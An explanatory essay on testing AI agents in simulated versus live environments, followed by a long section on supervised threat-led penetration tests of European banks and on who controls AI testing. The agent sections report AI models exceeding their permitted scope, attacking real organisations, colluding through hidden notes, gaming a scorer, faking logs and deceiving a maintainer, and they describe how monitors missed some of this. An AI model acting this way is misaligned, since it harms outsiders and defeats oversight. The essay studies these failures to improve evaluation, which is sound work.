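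The release date is harder to negotiate, because each week of delay costs the developer revenue and may let a competitor get ahead. Developers can save time by giving testers an early version of the model before it is finished, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. AISI later confirmed that its findings seemed to hold for the final version. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI had broken them, and AISI could not verify how well the final safeguards worked, though another day or two of testing might have been enough to do so.

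A developer could also pay outside testers to prepare between releases. Apollo needed time to design new experiments, and it could do much of the design on an older model before the next one is ready.

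## Simulated and live environments in tests of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools. It might spend hours running commands, reading each result before choosing the next one. When a chatbot fails a test, it produces harmful text that only the testers see, but an agent can damage real systems. Testers therefore usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the kind of system the agent would work on in real use.

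Testing an agent in a sandbox is much like keeping a penetration test off production systems, and it has the same weakness, because no copy matches the original in every way. However, a company that lets testers attack its live website accepts a risk to itself, while a sandbox mainly protects strangers who never agreed to take part. A human tester also knows which system is the copy, but an agent has only its instructions and what it can observe, and in several tests in 2026 the instructions were wrong.

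### What a sandbox leaves out

A sandbox contains no real people, so if a test needs a colleague or a suspicious software developer, another AI model can play the part. The result then depends partly on how easily that model is deceived.

A simulated environment may also lack a human supervisor. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6 Astra often asked its operator for approval. On the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early tests, it asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated message, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. A human supervisor would probably have refused, but the result is still a reason for concern about agents that work unattended.

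An agent in a sealed sandbox also cannot reach anyone it could hurt. If it publishes malicious software there, nobody installs it, so the testers see the attempt but not how far the damage would spread.

The agent may also recognise that it is in a sandbox, the problem that led Apollo to withhold its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It may then behave better than it otherwise would because testers could be watching, or attack more freely because it concludes that no real person can get hurt.

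### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI uses ExploitGym to measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It switches off the public product's filters for these tests. In July 2026, the sandbox was supposed to keep each agent away from the internet and from other agents. Agents installed software from an internal package store.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble began weeks earlier, in May, when agents in training runs could not get files they needed for their tasks and some began leaving notes for one another in the package store. By late May a team at OpenAI had seen the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. The package store crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the flaws it had found and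 restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 had joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a post with the same title as the report that within four hours the agents had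 a way to cheat on every problem. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

ExploitGym's scores could not have shown whether hundreds of agents worked together, because they record only whether each agent solved its own problem. The scores were also at risk because some agents tried to tamper with the logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake.

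The first signs that agents were cooperating and trying to get out appeared on OpenAI's own systems. One agent tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May, and another left a note in the package store on 12 May. Agents began using other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials only after that. A monitored sandbox could have shown the earlier conduct without harm to any outsider. The planned test was too narrow to measure it, and the people who saw signs of it did not treat them as findings.

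### Real companies in simulated tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

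All three incidents occurred in test environments from Irregular, a security testing firm. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which measure whether a model can break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, attacked it in four runs, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used what it obtained there to get into more of that company's systems. An internal research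 model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The search had missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test software kept it running. The model tried seven more times to quit and also broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic described the incident in a longer assessment in September, after searching about 481 million transcripts.

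If Irregular had sealed the sandbox as planned, these runs would probably have ended as ordinary failures to find the flag. Anthropic had never tested an exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no intended solution within its scope, and it saw no warning of misconduct this severe in its audits before release. The instructions didn't say which systems were in scope, so even the live runs were a poor test of whether Claude would obey a clear boundary.

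The problem also affected Irregular customers other than Anthropic. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website during the same kind of test, again because a fictional target shared its name with something real. OpenAI (2026) published this on 4 August and added that Irregular had reported related incidents involving other developers. The cases that Souly and colleagues cite as the basis for their simulation include a Reuters report, based on The Information, that a Meta model hacked another company during testing.

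### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misconduct by its models, because Claude had repeatedly described the internet as simulated. By September the company had changed its mind, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements, and that the models had tended to misread or disregard evidence that they were on the real internet.

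Part of the new evidence came from replays, in which Anthropic's researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed the information it saw, and recorded what it did next. Opus 4.7's behavior barely changed when it saw signs that the target was a real business, but changed substantially when it saw signs that it didn't have permission.

| Change to the Opus 4.7 transcript | Replays in which it acted against the real company |
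|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the researchers made the environment look more real, and stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence that the environment was real. The internal model's restraint may have been luck, because it stopped in only about one in twenty replays from the point where it had originally stopped.

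If a model acts in much the same way whether or not a target looks real, as Opus 4.7 did, a simulation should predict its behavior on the internet fairly well. But a simulation will make a model look worse than it is if the model stops only when it is sure that people could get hurt. The replays can't show which of these describes a new model, because they began with a transcript that had already gone wrong and many of them covered only a single step.

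### AISI's live runs

For its own test in July, AISI deliberately left internet access on because the agents needed it to download tools, as a human attacker would. To compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises, it ran seven models on them 122 times. AISI also had the developers' filters switched off.

Four days before the first of these runs, AISI had already reported that every model in its cyber tests sometimes took forbidden or out-of-scope actions. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) puts the rate at 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

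AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. No agent broke out of its sandbox, since the agents had internet access throughout.

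This was the only July test whose planned setup could have revealed attacks on outsiders, but AISI was not looking for them. Its general security monitoring detected odd network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

AISI's test design also contributed to the attacks on outsiders. The instructions did not tell agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs an error led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its scope. But some agents attacked outsiders even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

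### AISI's simulated runs

AISI then built a simulation based on these incidents. Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulates the internet and its users by inventing a plausible response to each of the agent's actions. Most scenarios begin with a summary of many hours of failed attempts at a hacking exercise, so the agent starts with few legitimate options left. The summary never suggests attacking outside software.

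GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The true rates in these scenarios may be higher, because many runs ended while the agent was still trying to open an account.

The 12% rate for Astra in OpenAI's system card came from an earlier version of the simulation, which had more mistakes that could reveal that it was a simulation. The rate rose when the simulation became more realistic, which suggests that Astra did not attack mainly because it noticed such mistakes. This is weak evidence, since the scenarios may also have changed and Astra sometimes gave the simulation as its reason for attacking. Astra also claimed to find mistakes that weren't there. In one run, it counted 63 characters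 in a string of 64 and concluded that the string was artificial.

Clearer rules helped a lot, as they had in the earlier version. When AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten most troublesome scenarios, complete attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49.

### Why the two sets of figures don't compare

The two tests measured different things, so the difference between 10 out of 122 (about 8%) and 29% does not show that agents behave much worse in simulations.

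| | Live runs | Simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven, including Mythos 5 (43 runs) and GPT-5.6 Sol (35) | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 |
| Situations | Two cyber ranges | 100 scenarios written to elicit out-of-scope attacks |
| Starting point | The beginning of the exercise | Usually after many failed attempts |
| What counts | Any unsanctioned action against outsiders | An attempt to deliver malicious code to an outside project |
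| Outsiders | Real | Played by an AI model |

The live average also combines models with very different rates. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). Astra wasn't in the live test, and Mythos 5 wasn't in the simulation.

GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both the simulated and live environments. In its one bad live run, it misused outside accounts and services but did not try to plant code in anyone's project, which is what the simulation measured. Its live score on that measure is therefore 0 out of 35. If its true rate were 6.3%, as in the simulation, there would be a 10% chance of seeing no such attack in 35 runs, so there are too few live runs to show that the simulated rate is too high.

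The live runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them.

The simulation is better for comparing models, because each one faces similar situations. GPT-6 Astra attacked at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that difference is informative even if neither rate resembles what would happen on the internet. It is less informative if Astra attacks more because it is better at recognising simulations. Souly and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the increase but can't say how much.

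### The cost of testing live

The best argument for live tests is that the real world contains things that designers leave out of simulations. AISI built the simulation only after it saw an agent try to deceive real people in this way for the first time.

Testing an agent in a live environment puts outsiders at risk. The organisations that Claude broke into didn't know there was a test. Testers also learn little relative to the harm, because a live incident happens only once. If an agent contacts the maintainer of an open-source project, testers can't repeat the exchange with a different first reply to see what the agent would have done.

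A live test does not ensure that an agent will treat its environment as real. Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation while it was on the real internet, so its behaviour there was no better a guide than a simulated test to what it would do when certain that its targets were real.

The case for live access also depends on what the testers want to measure. They can use a sealed sandbox with the tools inside to test whether a model can break into a network, though this is somewhat less realistic because the agent can't go and find a tool that nobody thought to provide. A test of whether the model would leave outsiders alone only works if the model thinks it can reach them, but a good simulation may convince it of that without live access.

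Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious runs in its review. It later resumed external evaluations, and now sets requirements for outside firms that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. A halt protects outsiders immediately, but Anthropic uses these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a halt is safe only if releases wait too. OpenAI restarted on 7 July and its agents got out again the next day, which is a good reason not to rush a restart.

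### Designs between a sealed copy and the open internet

Testers can keep the internet connection but restrict and monitor it. AISI is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action during a run. It will also require staff to justify internet access each time. Restrictions alone can fail, as they did when OpenAI's package store, which was meant to be a safe substitute for the internet, became the route out of the test environment.

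When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents, the ones that block actions live caught them reliably. Another kind, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated.

Testers could also leave the public product's filters on during live tests. Anthropic found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. Keeping the filters on makes a test much safer, but the results apply only to the filtered product.

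Testers can instead put realistic material into a closed environment. In OpenAI's test with a planted forbidden target, for example, an agent can break the rules without hurting anyone. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks its staff had given Codex, its coding agent. In that simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol, the opposite of AISI's ranking. Both rankings could be right, because ordinary coding work rarely leaves an agent with no legitimate way to finish.

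Anthropic has added simulated versions of the incidents to its standard tests. In one based on a hacking exercise with no solution inside its scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using their 30% rate to predict real-world behavior. These tests are most useful for checking whether training has fixed a known problem.

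Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges measure ability against real software, and solving one may require finding a previously unknown flaw. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra found several such flaws, some in widely used products. These findings are better evidence of ability against real systems than success against flaws that testers planted.

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with no planted route in, and AISI ran it without internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had expected the range to last much longer, and stressed that the results show the models' minimum abilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

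In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the success doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

In another case of a misplaced boundary, Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, though no passwords. The internet was off, so the error put no outsiders at risk. But it made a test of breaking in from outside closer to an assumed-breach test, so the results don't show whether the models could have got in by themselves. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

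## Tests whose scope is set by someone other than the tested organisation

A company that orders a penetration test usually hires the testers, sets the scope and decides who reads the results. AI developers have much the same control over the outside testers they invite. This gives the tested organisation several ways to get a better result without improving its security. It can leave out a system it knows is weak, choose testers who are unlikely to embarrass it, or withhold a bad report.

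The tested organisation can also narrow a test's scope without meaning to. A manager who has spent two years replacing a bank's payments system may think that the old one, which a few branches still use, isn't worth testing.

The argument for letting the organisation set the scope is that it knows its systems best. If a regulator wrote a bank's scope from scratch, the testers might spend weeks on an unimportant website and miss the machine that settles payments overnight. European financial regulators therefore leave most of the drafting to the bank, but an authority has to approve each major step.

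### Threat-led tests of European banks

Hielkema and Kleijmeer's paper on how the Dutch central bank developed these tests dates the first ones in the Netherlands to 2016. In 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) published a common method called TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming). The current version, the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), argues that ordinary penetration tests often examine one system in isolation and so don't show how an attacker could combine weaknesses in a bank's people, procedures and technology.

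The tests were voluntary until January 2025, when the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on computer security in finance, began to apply. Article 26, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (European Union, 2022), requires the institutions that authorities select to undergo a threat-led penetration test (TLPT) at least every three years. An authority can ask an institution to test more or less often, depending on the institution's risks.

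The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. They cover the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the financial system, payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year, the main stock exchanges and the largest insurers. Authorities can excuse an institution if its size or risks don't justify a test, and can add other institutions. The ECB is the authority for the euro area's most important banks.

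### Choosing the targets and the enemy

The bank begins by listing all its critical or important functions, such as making payments. For each one, it must say whether the function is in scope and why. The bank's board approves this document, and the authority then decides whether the proposed scope allows an effective test.

When an outside authority reviews the scope of a bank's test, it sees the exclusions beforehand and can object to them, a check that most penetration tests lack. But the authority sees only the functions that the bank has identified. If nobody at the bank realises that payments depend on an old server, the server won't be listed as an exclusion. An authority that has overseen tests at twenty other banks may know to ask about it.

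The document must also name any outside supplier that runs the systems behind a function. The ECB wants banks to consider including those suppliers' staff and equipment, which ordinary tests often exclude. Banks that share a supplier can take a pooled test, in which at least one scenario must cover the supplier's systems. The supplier still has to be willing to take part.

Next, the bank hires a threat intelligence provider, which must be an outside firm. Over about four weeks, its analysts study who might attack the bank and what those attackers could learn about it. They look for employees' passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's, and anything about the bank for sale on criminal websites. They propose scenarios with different attackers and methods.

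The bank's control team, the few employees who know about the test, selects at least three scenarios. Its leader must consider the analysts' recommendations and the authority's views, and the authority must approve the final intelligence report. Together, the scenarios must include an attack that stops a service, one that corrupts data and one that steals information. At most one scenario can be based on a speculative future threat.

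The analysts and the testers can work for the same company, but the European Commission requires them to be separate, and the analysts may not report to the testers' side. Without this separation, a firm good at phishing might conclude that phishing was the greatest threat to the bank.

The selection still favours known attackers, because the analysts have little evidence for including a method that nobody has yet used against banks. The one speculative scenario could include such a method, but the rules do not require the bank to use it.

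### Twelve weeks on live systems

The testers attack the systems that handle customers' money. They don't warn the staff who defend those systems, because defenders who expect an attack are more alert than usual.

The attack has to last at least 12 weeks, or 60 working days. In the earlier example of a system with 30 flaws, a test of that length would find about 22, compared with fewer than 12 in five days. This comparison overstates the longer test's advantage, because threat-led testers try to reach agreed targets, called flags, rather than list every flaw. They may also run their scenarios one after another, which could leave only four weeks for each.

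If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as an account on the internal network. As in an assumed breach, the testers can then examine the later steps of the attack. Their report has to list every leg-up, so a reader can tell which steps they managed by themselves.

The authority has to approve the test plan, which sets out the techniques testers may use and the ethical limits on deceiving staff. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), which covers the banks under its direct supervision, gives bribing, blackmailing and threatening employees as examples of forbidden actions. These bans are right, but a criminal gang might do all three, and even in a 12-week test the testers learn little about whether an employee would sell a password. A bank can partly make up for this by letting the testers play a malicious insider who already has an account.

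The two parties divide the main decisions as follows.

| Decision | The bank | The authority |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Drafts it and explains each exclusion | Approves it |
| Testers and analysts | Chooses and pays them | Can block a firm that doesn't meet the requirements |
| Scenarios | Selects at least three | Gives its views, then approves the intelligence report |
| Techniques | Agrees them with the testers | Approves the test plan |
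| Stopping | Can suspend the test in exceptional circumstances | Can refuse to certify the test |
| Results | Writes the summary and the plan for repairs | Approves the summary |

A bank could misuse the power to stop a test by ending an attack that was succeeding. The ECB expects any pause to have the agreement of its test manager, the official who oversees the test. But the regulation, which takes precedence over the ECB's guide, lets the control team's leader suspend a test if it threatens serious disruption, and doesn't expressly require the authority's consent first.

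A bank that misused this power would still be taking a risk, because the ECB can end a test that doesn't follow the rules and require the bank to repeat it. The ECB can also withhold the attestation, which certifies that the bank has met its legal duty. The bank can't end the attack on its own, since the control team, the testers, the analysts and the test managers all have to agree on when it ends.

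If the defenders notice the attack, the control team proposes a way to continue and the authority decides whether to accept it. One method is "catch and release", in which the testers resume the attack after the defenders catch them. Controllers in Millennium Challenge could also keep a contest going after one side had won, but in these tests the final summary includes the detection and any departure from the plan.

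### Who sees the results and who pays

The testers have four weeks to write a report for the control team, which passes it to the defenders and the authority's test managers. The defenders write their own account, and the two sides replay the attack together within ten weeks of its end. The bank then sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for repairing each weakness, with an analysis of its cause.

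The public sees none of these documents under the regulation. Testers may not disclose results without permission, and test managers can ask for versions without sensitive information, presumably because a collection of such reports would be useful to a thief. The Dutch and German central banks' *TIBER Short Read* describes a more limited form of sharing, in which firms can pass on their findings anonymously within a trusted group.

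Outsiders can learn more from CBEST, a similar British programme. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* combines the findings of 13 assessments without naming the firms. Testers used 469 tactics successfully, about 36 per assessment. They found passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares, unpatched systems, staff who fell for phishing, and help desks that did little or nothing to check who was calling.

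These are large, closely supervised firms, and some had the same two weaknesses as the imaginary payroll company: a password in a shared folder and a careless help desk. The most common scenarios involved suppliers, social engineering and malicious insiders. A customer who excludes suppliers and social engineering from an ordinary test would leave out the first two.

The published findings are much less useful for judging how secure the firms are. The Bank of England doesn't compare the 469 successes with the number of failed attempts, and it doesn't list what each firm left out of scope. A reader who sees fewer successes next year won't know whether the firms improved or the testers had less to attack.

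In the report, firms also rated their own ability to collect and use threat intelligence, and on average they scored themselves above target in every area. These ratings don't contradict the testers' findings, because using threat intelligence well is different from keeping attackers out. But firms may rate themselves generously, which is one reason the testers come from outside.

In Austria, the tested institution pays for everything, according to the *TIBER-AT Implementation Guide* (2025) from the country's central bank (OeNB) and financial regulator (FMA). The ECB gives cost as one reason for the usual three-year gap between tests. At the earlier example's invented price of $10,000 a day, a team would cost $600,000 for 60 working days, plus the analysts' fee and the bank's own staff time. A large bank can afford this, but a small one would probably gain more from spending the money on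 repairs.

### How a bank can still weaken the test

Even with the authority's approval, a conflict of interest remains because the bank hires the testers who are supposed to expose its weaknesses. *Biases in Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (2025), by two staff members of the Austrian central bank (OeNB), reports that banks often use firms they already know, sometimes the same ones that helped build their defences. Such a firm may look mainly at what it has worked on before, and has little reason to reveal its own mistakes.

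The article suggests that banks should change testers regularly and write contracts that reward finding serious problems. The rules partly address testers' independence by requiring banks supervised by the ECB to use external testers every time, while some other institutions can use their own employees for two tests out of three. External testers can still have a reason to please the bank if they want to be hired again.

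The authors also worry that banks will treat a compulsory test as something to pass, although officially it has no pass or fail result. A bank that expects its supervisors to act on every weakness may choose safer scenarios or write its summary in a way that hides what went wrong. The officials who oversee the tests may fear blame for a later breach and share more of the findings with the bank's supervisors than TIBER originally intended, which makes banks even more cautious.

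The paper's remedy is to separate the officials who oversee the test from those who supervise the bank. The European Commission strongly encourages this for individual test managers. However, the ECB's testing team is part of the department that carries out on-site inspections, which the paper gives as its example of what banks fear. The bank's supervisors also assess the test results and the repair plan.

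Still, it would be odd for a supervisor to do nothing after learning that a thief could empty a bank's accounts. A reasonable compromise might be to penalise a bank for failing to repair a weakness but not for revealing it. The paper doesn't count the banks that have gamed a test, and compulsory testing is too new for anyone to know how often this happens. Its warning is still worth taking seriously because one of its authors works on the team that oversees these tests in Austria.

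### Who decides in tests of AI models

In several AI testing arrangements, someone other than the developer makes at least one of the main decisions. The table compares these arrangements with a bank's test.

| Test | Who picks the threat model | Who grants access | Who can stop it | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-led test of a bank | The bank, from outside analysts' proposals and with the authority's approval | The bank, under a legal duty | The bank, in exceptional circumstances; the ECB for its own banks | No duty on anyone to publish |
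| Tester invited by an AI developer | Usually the tester, within what the developer's access allows | The developer | Either | The tester, often after a check for secrets |
| Government institute with voluntary access | The institute | The developer | Either | The institute, subject to what it has agreed |
| Independent researcher | The researcher | Nobody, if the product is public | The developer, by closing the account | The researcher |

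Testing by government institutes shows why the choice of threat model matters. Because AISI could design its own test of whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its permitted targets, it found violations that OpenAI's test had missed. An authority that could only approve or reject OpenAI's test plan might well have approved it, because the plan was sensible.

Independent researchers have the most freedom to choose what they look for, but a company's terms of use may forbid them to attack its model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for good-faith safety research. The promise not to sue would give researchers some of the protection that a penetration tester gets from signed permission. Neither promise would give them access to more than the public product, so they still couldn't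 test a model before its release or without its filters.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, calls for standard flaw reports and a way to send them to every developer whose models might be affected. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the rest exposed.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closer to the rules for banks. Developers who sign it have to consider four kinds of severe risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control, so they can't leave any of these out of their threat model entirely. They also have to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a developer has searched and can't find anybody qualified. A bank in that position still has to take the test, though it may hire less qualified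 testers if it takes precautions.

Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028 under SB 315. How much an audit adds depends on the standard the auditor holds the company to. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework can catch a skipped test but has to accept the developer's choice of which harms the framework covers.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator could see internal incidents and the developer's own test results. METR says a traditional pre-release test can't replace this access. How useful the arrangement is will depend on the other three questions in the table. If the company can end the placement at any time and must approve every publication, much of what the evaluator learns may never reach anyone outside the company.

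AI developers couldn't use the banks' timetable unchanged. If everybody uses all the time the rules allow, the process takes more than a year from the authority's first letter to the final summary, while Apollo Research had less than two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6. But an authority could approve the threat model, the testers and the terms of publication between releases, so that only the attack would need the new model.

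### What a report has to disclose

People with no say in the scope can still judge it if the report describes it well. The European Commission's list of what a bank's final summary must contain is a good starting point. The summary has to give the scope, the reasons for including or excluding each function, the flags that the testers did and did not capture, the attack paths they tried, any leg-ups and any changes to the plan.

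The attestation has to give the dates of the test, the length of the attack and the functions in scope, including any that the testers never reached. It can omit which functions the bank left out and whether the testers captured anything. A reader who has only the attestation can tell that a proper test took place, but not whether the bank did well.

An AI developer's system card can have the same weakness. Suppose two companies each report that outside experts found no universal jailbreak. At the first company, three professionals spent 200 hours attacking the finished product on biology and cybersecurity. At the second, twenty volunteers spent an afternoon on an early version, asking only about biology, and the company then changed the filters. Both reports are true, but only the first gives much reassurance.

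To tell them apart, a reader needs to know which version the testers had, which safeguards were on, who the testers were and how long they worked. The card should also list the subjects the testers weren't allowed to test or weren't asked to, whether the developer could edit their conclusions, and, if someone stopped the test early, who did and why. The developer already knows all this, and most of it would fit on one page.

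STREAM, a reporting standard published in 2025, goes further for tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Developers who follow it explain which threat a test is meant to measure, how they built and graded it, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how people perform on the same questions. A reader can then ask whether a low score means that the model is harmless or that the test was poor. The standard is less helpful for harms that a developer never tested for, since there is no result to report.

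Developers can fairly object that a public list of untested subjects would show attackers where to look. Naming a particular untested toxin, for example, could do real harm. Under the banks' rules, the authority can see the full list of exclusions without publishing it. An AI developer could similarly give a government institute its full list and publish a broader version, such as "biology: four of nine planned topics tested". Readers would know that more than half of the planned topics were untested, and attackers would learn very little.
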